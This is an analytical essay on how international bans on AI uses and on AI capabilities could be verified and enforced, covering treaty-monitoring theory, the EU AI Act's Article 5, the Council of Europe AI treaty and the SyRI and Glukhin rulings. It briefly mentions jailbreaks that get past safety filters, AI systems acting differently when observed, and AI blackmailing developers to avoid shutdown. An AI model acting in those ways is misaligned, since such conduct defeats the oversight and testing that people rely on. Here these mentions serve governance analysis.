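# Verifying and enforcing bans on AI uses and bans on AI capabilities: can one compliance system serve both?

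## What are the two kinds of AI ban, and what does a compliance system have to do?

International proposals to prohibit some artificial intelligence (AI) take two forms. A *use ban* forbids using an AI system for a stated purpose, such as giving citizens a score that decides how the state treats them. A *capability prohibition* forbids building or holding an AI system that exceeds a stated level of ability, or a stated limit on a measurable proxy for ability, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Campaigners and diplomats call both "red lines". Either kind needs a *compliance system*, meaning the bodies and procedures that collect information on whether people follow the rule, judge breaches and respond to them. States have long experience with such systems in human rights law and arms control. It is an open question whether one system could handle both kinds of ban.

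### Uses and abilities

Use bans usually target social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for prohibiting both, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments. The European Union's AI Act made several such bans binding law. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists among them a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The software in such cases can be ordinary. Police can use the same camera network to find a lost child or to follow a dissident, and a use ban forbids the second use without removing the network. Anyone checking for a breach therefore has to find out who used the system, on whom and for what.

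Capability prohibitions are mostly still proposals. The Call's organisers give as examples a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. A cap on training compute would be another. (Compute is the calculation that chips perform, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) Scientists have backed limits of this kind since at least March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These prohibitions apply whatever a system is for. A company that built a self-copying system to cure cancer would be in breach when training ended, even if the system had not yet affected anyone.

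Campaigners mostly speak of "behaviours" rather than capabilities, and they don't all mean the same thing by the word. The Call's organisers say it means "what the AI systems can do". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines a behavioural red line as a constraint that developers build into a system, so that it refuses, say, every request for help with a biological weapon. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but always refused would satisfy that rule and still break a ban on the capability. The difference matters because people write "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety filters, and a jailbroken model can use the ability it was built to withhold.

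Many rules fall between the two kinds. A ban on selling software whose only function is to score citizens looks like a capability ban because it binds the maker before anyone uses the product, but it still forbids a purpose. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* includes a similar rule, that publicly deployed systems must not be able to generate sexual abuse material of children. The report, from The Future Society, a non-profit that co-launched the Call, records a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. One of the Call's examples is a true hybrid, since it covers only systems that out-persuade human experts *and* that someone uses to manipulate large populations.

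A limit on training compute is an indirect ban on capabilities, so a developer can breach it by building a large, harmless system or comply with it while building a small, dangerous one. Participants in London worried about the second case, because better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of compute.

The line between uses and abilities also doesn't match the line between human rights and security. Letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons is a use, and the Call's organisers list it as one, yet nobody would expect to enforce that ban through individual complaints. For designers of a compliance system, the sharpest contrast is between use bans that protect identifiable people, such as the ban on social scoring, and bans on abilities that threaten everyone at once.

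### The five tasks

A compliance system has five jobs. Those bound by the rule *declare* what they are doing. Someone *detects* conduct that may break the rule, whether or not it was declared. Someone with authority *judges* whether it is a breach. Someone *responds* to stop or penalize the breach. And people harmed by the breach get *redress*, such as an end to the practice, deletion of their data or compensation. Here is how this might work in two invented cases: a city that scores its residents and uses the scores to ration housing, and a company that trains a system above the permitted level of ability.

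| Task | The city (use ban) | The company (capability prohibition) |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The city publishes the AI tools it uses and their purposes | The company or its government reports chips, sites and large training runs |
| Detect | A family loses its place in the queue and complains | Inspectors find an undeclared run, or an insider talks |
| Judge | A court weighs purpose, effects and exceptions | Technical experts decide whether the system exceeds the limit |
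| Respond | An order to stop, perhaps a fine | A halt to training, with pressure from other states if the government resists |
| Give redress | The city deletes the scores and reopens its housing decisions | Usually nobody has a claim yet |

In the city's case, much of the difficulty comes after the facts are known. The family knows that something happened to it, but the city replies that it was running a fraud check, and someone has to decide whether a fraud check with those inputs and consequences is social scoring. Detection isn't always this easy, since a person whom the police watch in secret may never find out.

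Participants at The Future Society's session wanted people to have a real way to contest AI-driven decisions that affect their lives. They named trade secrecy as a structural barrier, because a firm can refuse to explain its system on the ground that doing so would reveal intellectual property. Without redress, a use ban would fail to achieve much of its purpose, since people harmed by a breach would remain harmed.

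In the company's case, enforcement depends almost entirely on declaration and detection. A training run can proceed without hurting anyone, so there may be no victim to complain. The response also has to be quick. Fines and even prison sentences may deal with some harms, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that they cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control. After a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay compensation.

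Judging is hard in the company's case too, for more technical reasons. The OECD-site essay contrasts self-replication, which consists of identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which has less clear boundaries. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer counts as power-seeking, or whether gathering computing power for a harmless task set by the user does. The essay proposes defining what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area by working through cases. Some of the London participants were more pessimistic, at least about self-improvement, because developers already use AI to improve AI and any threshold on that continuous process looks arbitrary. Advanced systems have also acted differently when they detected that someone was observing them, which makes the tests a judge would rely on less trustworthy. A compute threshold removes most of this trouble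 because it is just a number, but it is less accurate.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Monitoring* is gathering information about conduct over time. *Verification* is when one party, or a body acting for all parties, checks that another party's statements about its conduct are true and complete. *Enforcement* is action that stops a breach or penalizes the party responsible. A committee that reads a government's own account of its surveillance practices is monitoring. It can start to verify if it can send people to inspect the servers, but it cannot enforce if the most it can do afterwards is publish criticism. None of the three terms covers redress, so a discussion that uses only those terms can easily overlook it.

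Most of the difficulty is in checking that declarations are "complete". The Call's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of 100% of declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That impressive figure excludes any stockpiles that states did not declare. Many current proposals for AI verification have the same limit, because they consist of testing systems that a developer hands over. Independent evaluation before deployment had strong support in London. The OECD-site essay goes further and would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, though it grants that for many current language models they probably cannot.

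Such tests can confirm a statement about a known system, but they can't find a system that nobody mentioned. Compute accounting can help find one by tracking how many AI chips exist, where they are and how much calculation they have done. Some London participants wanted companies to disclose large AI workloads and wanted cloud providers to keep logs, so that regulators could see where developers train powerful systems.

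Four kinds of institution share the five tasks. A court hears disputes and issues binding orders, including orders to pay compensation. A regulator is a public agency that supervises companies under national law and can investigate and fine them without waiting for anyone to sue. A treaty body, in the UN sense, is a committee of independent experts that reviews states' periodic reports on how they carry out a human rights treaty and considers complaints from individuals. An inspectorate is a staff of specialists with the right to enter sites, take measurements and compare what they find with what a state declared. The Call's organisers have in mind the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material.

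### Two appeals and what came of them

Proposals to put both kinds of ban on one list predate the current campaign. Randolph and Rotenberg recount that the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text, included both a prohibition on social scoring and a duty to terminate systems no longer under human control.

The Global Call brought the combination to the UN. Organisers launched it on 22 September 2025, as the General Assembly opened, with more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The number later passed 300. The signatories include Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

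The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its short text contains no specific prohibitions. The organisers list some in their answers to common questions, including bans on social scoring, mass surveillance and self-replicating systems, but say the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any particular line. They want any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body, with enforcement divided between the treaty itself, national regulators and a technical body like the IAEA. They don't mention a complaint procedure for people whom a state has scored or watched, though a national regulator could presumably add one. The proposal looks designed mainly for bans on capabilities rather than bans on uses.

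The campaign may also be giving the surveillance bans less priority. The organisers report that six risk domains came up at every workshop they held after the launch: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Social scoring and surveillance are not among them. However, participants at the London session did raise human rights and justice as a separate domain that included political surveillance.

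A year after the launch, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar demand when he opened the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. The UN Office at Geneva (UNOG) posted a transcript, *HRC63* (2026). Türk used the language of a capability ban when he told the Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". He said that, at a minimum, countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines", and "we need independent verification".

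Türk did not specify which lines he meant or who would do the verifying. His reference to supply chains suggests chips, which would call for the tools of arms control rather than those of his own office. Later in the speech, he warned that chronic underfunding and a cash crisis endanger the work of the treaty bodies, so the existing human rights system is short of money for its current work.

A week later Türk wrote to governments and AI developers, urging them to work through multilateral forums towards governing frontier models (the most advanced ones), "grounded in international human rights law" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

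There had been a good deal of diplomacy by early December 2026, though it is hard to say how much of it either appeal caused. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. After a White House meeting at the end of that month, leading AI firms signed a softer, "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

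The Paris Declaration of 10 November is a political commitment that falls some way short of a treaty. Its signatories reaffirm a common responsibility for safe AI and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A day later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant summed up the longer record in the headline *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) ("A five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress"). The article's summary cites a project called AI100 for the view that rules on AI risk are possible only if the United States and China cooperate.

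Participants at The Future Society's session had more or less expected this. They thought governments would avoid binding international limits while competing over AI, and they preferred to work through procurement rules, sector regulation and coordinated enforcement of existing law. Many also warned that red lines risk becoming purely symbolic without enforceable technical verification.

On 19 November, Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) reported another warning from Türk about the concentration of power behind AI. Five days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked nations to put AI safety safeguards in place within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. That deadline would fall in late November 2027, almost eleven months after the one in the Global Call.

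## Why do human rights treaties and arms control treaties monitor compliance differently?

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), governments let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. Under most human rights treaties, governments have to do little more than report on themselves. Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that how a treaty is monitored depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach, and on whether those victims can easily detect the breach themselves. This explanation is more specific than saying that a foreign bomb worries a government more than a foreign prison does, and it gives some idea of what to expect from new treaties.

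### Who is harmed, and who can tell

Dai assumes that states design treaties, follow their own interests and have limited money for monitoring. A state will pay for monitoring only if it wants to know about breaches, which depends on who the victims are. When a country secretly builds nuclear weapons, the victims are other states, which have good reason to protect themselves. Torture victims are usually the country's own residents, and the government that ought to speak for them abroad is the one torturing them. Trade is somewhere in between. When a country illegally blocks imports, companies in other countries lose money, and their governments usually take up the complaint unless a stronger domestic interest objects. Dai calls interests "aligned" when the victims' own government wants to protect them.

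A government that does want to know will still look for the easiest way to find out, and relying on victims is easy if they notice the breach without trying. Dai tests whether the effect of the breach is apparent and whether the people affected can tell who caused it. Victims must meet both conditions to be useful monitors. A prisoner beaten by guards knows what happened and who did it. Fishing crews may see that there are fewer fish without knowing whose boats took too many. Ozone depletion fails the first test because people cannot feel the ozone layer thinning.

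Putting the two questions together gives four ways to monitor a treaty, with Dai's examples in brackets:

| | Victims can easily detect the breach and its source | Victims cannot easily detect them |
|---|---|---|
| Their government wants to protect them | Victims tell their governments, which complain (world trade rules) | A treaty organisation looks for breaches (the NPT, the International Monetary Fund) |
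| Their government does not | Victims and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) monitor (human rights treaties) | NGOs monitor (many environmental treaties) |

States fund International Atomic Energy Agency inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they badly want to know about secret bomb programmes and no one will volunteer the information. Other countries feel no effect from such a programme unless the government tests a weapon, and the people who know about the work are sworn to secrecy. South Africa, for example, kept its nuclear activities out of public view for about twenty years.

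Under human rights treaties, by contrast, the victims usually know about a breach at once, and the hard part is getting the information out of the country. NGOs do much of that work. In 1987 two Nigerian lawyers founded an organisation whose staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons. The lawyers' report attracted the press, then international human rights groups. A victim who complains may attract more abuse, while everyone else shares the benefit. Dai points out that the prospect of redress gives victims a personal reason to come forward. If that's right, providing redress under a ban on AI uses also helps detect breaches, and a designer who cuts it to save money will find out about fewer of them.

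States can in principle complain at the UN on behalf of other countries' victims, but they hardly ever do. The International Service for Human Rights counts only three state-to-state complaints registered in the fifty-year history of the treaty bodies. According to BIICL's *Inter-State Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, all three date from 2018, two by Qatar (against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and one by Palestine against Israel. Such cases are more common at the European Court of Human Rights. Dai suggests that states are reluctant partly because a government voting for strong human rights monitoring of others is also voting for strong monitoring of itself.

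### Where AI rules fall

Dai's tests carry over to AI fairly easily, though some of the results are less tidy than the treaty examples:

| | Victims can easily detect the breach and its source | Victims cannot easily detect them |
|---|---|---|
| Their government wants to protect them | A state openly uses scores to shut out another country's citizens | A secret training run above the permitted level; some surveillance of foreigners |
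| Their government does not | A state scores its own residents and tells them so when it refuses a service | Secret surveillance or manipulation of a state's own people; many exported surveillance systems |

In the invented city that scores its residents to ration housing, a family that loses its place in the queue notices the effect, so it passes Dai's first test. It may well fail the second, because it could blame a careless clerk or a shortage of flats and never learn that there was a score. If the law made the city disclose the score whenever it affected a decision, the family could again monitor compliance with little effort. A use ban's position in the table therefore depends partly on how lawmakers write it.

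The family's government might also support it, since a national government may be happy to stop a city or a private company from scoring people. Dai's model mostly concerns breaches by states. Breaches by companies look more like the environmental cases, where governments want to protect their citizens but also want to spare their industries the cost.

Of all the bans discussed here, a ban on secret surveillance seems the most likely to go unmonitored. The targets may never find out, and a person whom an AI system has manipulated may think that they changed their own mind. When a government secretly watches or manipulates its own people, it is unwilling to enforce the ban, as is usual with human rights abuses, but the victims may not know that they have anything to report. That leaves NGOs. They have done useful work on the environment, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping hundreds of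 tons of low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But a search of a police database is much harder to observe than a ship at sea, because almost no one outside the police can see it. NGOs would have to rely on leaks, purchasing records and the occasional court case.

A secret training run resembles the violations that the NPT covers. If the system could escape control or help someone build a pathogen, other states could be victims, so they have a reason to protect themselves. The danger is also latent, so by the time victims could report a violation, it may be too late for monitoring to help.

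The match with the NPT is imperfect in two ways. First, Dai's model depends on what governments believe their interests to be. Everyone understands what a nuclear weapon does, but a government that thinks loss of control is science fiction won't see itself as a potential victim, and won't pay to detect training runs that could lead to it. Second, Dai argues that central monitoring is established when a few powerful states want it enough to bear the full cost, as the nuclear powers did when they wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The states with the most money and expertise for monitoring AI would also have the most advanced developers, so they would be paying for inspections mainly of their own developers.

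Surveillance of foreigners is a harder case. When one state uses AI to track another state's citizens, at home or abroad, the victims can't see it, but their government has a reason to object and may have a counter-intelligence service that can detect it. This looks closer to arms control than to human rights. But the victims' government may run a similar programme or receive some of the results, which would give it good reason not to support an inspectorate.

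Exported systems are even harder to monitor. When a company sells a surveillance system to a foreign government that uses it against its own people, no state has an obvious reason to protect the victims, because their own government is the offender and the seller's government may want the sale. A dissident may know that the police were watching but not who made the software. Exports do leave contracts and invoices, however, and Dai describes TRAFFIC, a network of NGOs that has been particularly useful in tracking the wildlife trade. A similar network might work for surveillance exports, although a software licence is harder to recognise at a border than a wildlife product such as rhinoceros horn.

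### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists call the two basic methods of finding breaches *police patrols* and *fire alarms*, terms Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used in 1984 to describe how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a police patrol, officials search for violations whether or not anyone has complained. A fire alarm is a procedure that lets affected people report violations, so officials can wait for reports. Fire alarms are cheaper for governments because someone else does the searching.

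*Information and International Agreements*, a draft paper by Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), applies the idea to treaties. They expect the monitoring method to depend on who can see a breach. If everyone can see it, as with a nuclear test above ground, states can watch for themselves. If mainly the victims know, fire alarms should work. If the breach is secret, as with a hidden chemical weapons plant, someone has to patrol. They note that fire crews, unlike police officers, generally don't patrol, because fires don't run away or burn out without leaving a trace.

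Secret surveillance and secret training runs are both at the hidden end of this scale, so both seem to need patrols. Under Dai's theory, governments also have much more reason to pay for patrols against the training runs.

Koremenos and Raustiala also analysed the contents of 235 agreements, picked at random from the UN's treaty collection within four fields: economics, the environment, human rights and security.

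| | Human rights | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with a monitoring system | 24 of 42 | 29 of 47 |
| Of those: monitoring on a regular basis only | 12% | 48% |
| Only after an allegation | 12% | 14% |
| Both | 54% | 28% |
| On-site inspection, among agreements that provide for data collection | 16% | 83% |

(The monitoring rows don't add up to 100% because some agreements leave the method unspecified.)

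Human rights treaties are about as likely as security treaties to have some monitoring, but they are much less likely to provide for inspections. The inspection figures rest on a small sample. Only 76 agreements across the four fields provide for data collection, and judging by the percentages, about 3 of 19 human rights agreements and 15 of 18 security agreements provide for inspections. A few different treaties in the sample would change these figures considerably, though probably not enough to close the gap.

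More than half of the monitored human rights agreements in the table use both fire alarms and patrols, so human rights can't simply be matched with fire alarms and security with patrols. But "regular" monitoring includes self-reporting, so a government that reports on its own conduct every few years counts as regularly monitored. Investment treaties rely most heavily on fire alarms. Among those with monitoring, 93% act only on allegations, mostly made by investors with money at stake.

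Both kinds of treaty often involve international organisations. Koremenos (2016), in *Monitoring provisions*, reports that 63% of human rights agreements delegate monitoring to an existing intergovernmental organisation. The introduction to the same book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, gives the same figure for disarmament agreements that involve such organisations. Both percentages appear to count only agreements with monitoring. The organisations have quite different powers, however. Human rights bodies read governments' reports, which is much less intrusive than entering government buildings, as arms control inspectors can.

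The draft statistically tests why states choose monitoring. When states would have trouble telling whether others were complying, the estimated chance that an agreement provided for monitoring rose from 44% to 92%. Uncertainty clearly affected whether an agreement gave the monitoring to someone other than the member states only when it was combined with other problems that tempt states to cheat. The estimated chance of outside monitoring was then 71%. The draft calls these results very preliminary, but they suggest that governments will accept some monitoring whenever they can't see what others are doing, and will give up control of it mainly when they also fear cheating.

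Dai claims that victims detect breaches easily, whereas Koremenos and Raustiala classify compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties, as extremely hard to determine. Both can be true, because a prisoner may know exactly what happened while foreign governments know nothing about it.

### Reciprocity

Information about a breach is more valuable to a state that can act on it. In arms control, the obvious response is to breach the agreement too. Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI systems above some level of ability. Each would most like to keep training while the other stops, but both would rather stop together than race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The halt can last if each state expects its rival to resume training in response to cheating. The rival can respond only if it detects the cheating,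 so both states have a reason to want monitoring.

The threat of retaliation in kind does not support a ban on states scoring their own citizens. If a rival starts scoring its people, the first state can respond by scoring its own, but this harms the first state's citizens without harming the rival. Koremenos and Raustiala say of the Covenant that another state's defection "does not make me wish I had defected as well". Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, likewise finds that countries have little incentive to police human rights breaches, because a state's abuse of its own citizens does not directly harm other states.

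International law reflects the same difference. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states in *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) that human rights treaties "are not a web of inter-State exchanges of mutual obligations". Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious enough breach by one party can normally allow others to suspend a treaty. As Ulfstein, Marauhn and Zimmermann explain in *Making Treaties Work*, this does not apply to provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. Otherwise, torture in one country could release another from its promise not to torture.

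Reciprocity depends on who gets hurt, regardless of how the treaty is labeled. One convention that Koremenos and Raustiala count as a human rights agreement gives foreign workers equal compensation for accidents. Each country wants its own workers abroad to be treated well but would rather not spend money on foreigners at home, so retaliation would hurt, and the agreement has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A ban on surveillance of foreigners could work similarly.

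Reciprocity has limits in arms control too. Ulfstein and his co-authors see little point in suspending treaties that protect collective interests, such as those on arms reduction. This objection has some force for AI. If a government fears that a rival's training run could end in a loss of human control, starting its own run adds a second chance of the same disaster. A threat to copy the breach is more believable when the banned system would mainly give its owner an advantage, such as better cyberattacks. When the system endangers everyone, a government would still want early warning, but it would need a response other than copying the breach.

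### What states choose and what works

Dai's theory is about which monitoring arrangements states adopt, and Dai explicitly does not claim that these catch the most breaches. Hathaway's study gives some reason to doubt that they do. It compared treaty membership with human rights ratings for 166 countries over nearly forty years. Breaches appeared to be common, and after accounting for other influences, ratification was quite often associated with *worse* ratings than expected. This doesn't show that treaties cause abuse, since governments with bad records may be keener to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about the countries that do. But Hathaway suggests that when monitoring is weak, a government can get credit for signing and then feel less pressure to change. A government that wants the credit without changing would therefore have good reason to prefer weak monitoring.

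Human rights bodies should not simply copy arms control inspections. Dai warns against this kind of borrowing in the case of environmental treaties, for which some people had proposed inspections like those of the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections last only if governments keep funding them and admitting inspectors, which they do when they want the information. A social scoring treaty could give its committee every power that the IAEA has, and the committee could still lack money or visas. Copying in the other direction is no better, because a complaints office for dangerous training runs might go a long time before there was a victim to file a complaint.

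The theory describes tendencies, and states sometimes accept more monitoring than it would predict, such as international visits to places of detention. Dai also thinks treaty designers can do a lot by making it easier for people who already have information to pass it on. At the International Labour Organization, worker and employer representatives sit alongside governments on the committee concerned, so someone there is likely to know if a government's report is misleading. Except during the Second World War, the organisation has received over 80% of the reports due each year. In 1992, only 59 of the 113 parties to the Covenant were up to date with theirs. A treaty on social scoring could similarly give tenants' groups and trade unions a formal place in its reviews, though that would do much less for people who don't know they are being watched.

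## How is a ban on an AI use enforced, and how well does that work?

Suppose the police in an EU city connect their street cameras to software that compares every passing face with a list of people who have attended protests. The EU's AI Act forbids this. A resident on the list finds out and wants the police to stop, delete the data and pay compensation. Several institutions could help, but most act only after someone complains, and the process is slow.

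### From the street to the UN

The resident may have to go through most of these steps:

| Step | Who has to act | How long it takes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The police, then a judge or independent authority | Before use, or within 24 hours in an emergency | The police never ask |
| Discovery | The resident, a journalist or an insider | No limit | Nobody outside the police finds out |
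| Complaint | A national regulator | Often many months | The regulator lacks staff or drops the case |
| Lawsuit | The resident and a lawyer | Often two years or more, with an appeal | Cost, or lack of proof |
| International claim | The European Court of Human Rights or the UN Human Rights Committee | Usually several more years | The government ignores the ruling |
| Periodic report | The government, then the Committee | About every eight years | The report is late or evasive |

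Permission matters because the ban on live facial recognition has exceptions. Police can use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow these uses, and police must notify regulators of each one. A regulator who reads the notifications may notice a police force that applies the exceptions too broadly, but won't learn from them about a force that uses the software without reporting it.

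The ban also covers only "real-time" identification. If officers save the footage and search it the next day, the Act treats the software as high-risk and allows it under certain conditions. The resident can't tell from the street which of the two the police are doing.

Police use of an AI system is easiest to discover when they use it openly. In December 2017, Ed Bridges, a resident of Cardiff in Wales, saw the words "Automatic Facial Recognition" on a police van. The cameras had probably already scanned him. He sued, lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. That was fairly quick for such a case, and the police had never denied using the system.

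The resident in the EU city can complain to two kinds of regulator. Under the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach can write to the country's market surveillance authority, an agency that checks whether products are legal. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so NGOs can complain too. But the agency only has to take the complaint into account, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Data protection law gives victims more recourse, because they can take the data protection authority to court if it hasn't reported on the complaint's progress within three months.

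Either regulator could order the police to stop, but it might not be able to fine them, because the AI Act lets each country decide how far its regulators can fine public bodies. A company could be fined millions for the same breach.

The resident would have to go to court to get compensation. The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to it, so the claim would have to rest on data protection law or the country's general rules on damages. A judge who is unsure what the ban covers can ask the EU's Court of Justice, which typically takes more than a year to answer.

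A resident who loses in the highest national court has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. That court would decide whether the surveillance violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but it wouldn't apply the AI Act. It could award the resident money. Governments are legally bound to carry out its judgments, and a committee of their representatives checks that they do.

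The resident could instead go to the UN Human Rights Committee, though not to both bodies at once. The Committee asks the government to reply to its findings within 180 days, but they don't bind the government the way a court judgment does. The matter may come up again when the Committee next reviews the country's periodic report, perhaps because an NGO raises it, but by then the police may have replaced the software.

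### Article 5 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices forbidden under Article 5. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, scraping the internet for photos to build facial recognition databases, and some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime. The ninth, on sexual images, took effect on 2 December 2026.

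National authorities do most of the enforcement. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name them, and many missed the deadline. The penalties also began to apply on that date, so for the first six months the bans had no fines behind them. (The Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models, and since August 2026 it can evaluate them and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.)

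The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. The lower limit is sensible for a small firm that makes a mistake, but it may not deter one whose whole business is the banned product.

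The newest ban targets "nudifiers", apps that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. It covers realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and material showing child sexual abuse. A person or organisation using an AI system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. A provider breaks it by offering a system meant for that purpose. Even without that intention, a provider breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

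A general image generator can therefore be illegal because of what it can do. This ban is easier to check than one on social scoring, because an official can open an account, type in some requests and look at the results without waiting for a victim. However, testing for images of child abuse raises legal problems of its own.

Regulators don't seem to have fined anyone under Article 5 yet. The first enforcement test reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) concerned incidents at AI laboratories rather than social scoring or surveillance. The lack of a well-known case could mean that companies have withdrawn the banned products or that nobody has looked very hard, and we can't tell which from the number of fines.

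### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty is not yet in force, although some websites say it has been since 2025. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed no other ratification. The treaty will enter into force no sooner than three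 months after the fifth ratification.

The treaty requires each party to consider whether some AI uses are so incompatible with human rights that it should ban or suspend them, but it doesn't itself ban social scoring or any other specific use. Its articles on remedies are more demanding. Parties must make sure that authorities document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that affected people get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent body. That documentation might help the resident of the EU city more than another statement of the right to privacy would.

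International supervision is light. Each party reports to a conference of the other parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The treaty creates no committee of independent experts and no international procedure for individual complaints. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they are still supposed to respect international law when carrying them out. A police force could at least argue that the treaty doesn't apply to its list of protesters because the list is a security measure.

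Parties to the treaty can choose how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Ratification therefore adds little to the rules that the AI Act, including Article 5, already sets for companies in the EU.

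### SyRI, Glukhin and Clearview

The best-known rulings on this kind of AI use relied on older privacy law, without any specific ban on AI.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from many public agencies and flagged people who seemed likely to be cheating. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. A group of NGOs sued in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them. Dutch law allows associations to sue in the public interest, so they didn't have to find someone SyRI had flagged.

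The Dutch government refused to reveal SyRI's risk model, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to it. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody could check how the system reached its results and that the people it flagged might never find out. They also saw a risk of discrimination against poorer people and people with a migration background. The secrecy therefore counted against the government, although it could easily have left the claimants without enough evidence to win.

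The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". The court had ruled against one badly controlled system, which left the government free to try again with more safeguards.

Nikolay Glukhin's case reached a much higher court but achieved less in practice. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the trip on social media, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of live cameras. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280 at the time) for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

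On 4 July 2023, almost four years after the metro trip, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and right to private life. It awarded him €9,800 in damages plus costs. The judges considered the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester especially hard to justify. Under the AI Act, only the live search could breach the ban, and the other search would fall under different rules.

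By the time of the ruling, Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention. It had left on 16 September 2022 with 2,129 judgments and decisions not fully implemented, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). Russia remained legally bound to carry out rulings on earlier events, including Glukhin's, but in June 2022 it had passed a law against enforcing any that became final after 15 March of that year. Glukhin therefore had little prospect of collecting the money, though the judgment is useful to people challenging facial recognition elsewhere in Europe.

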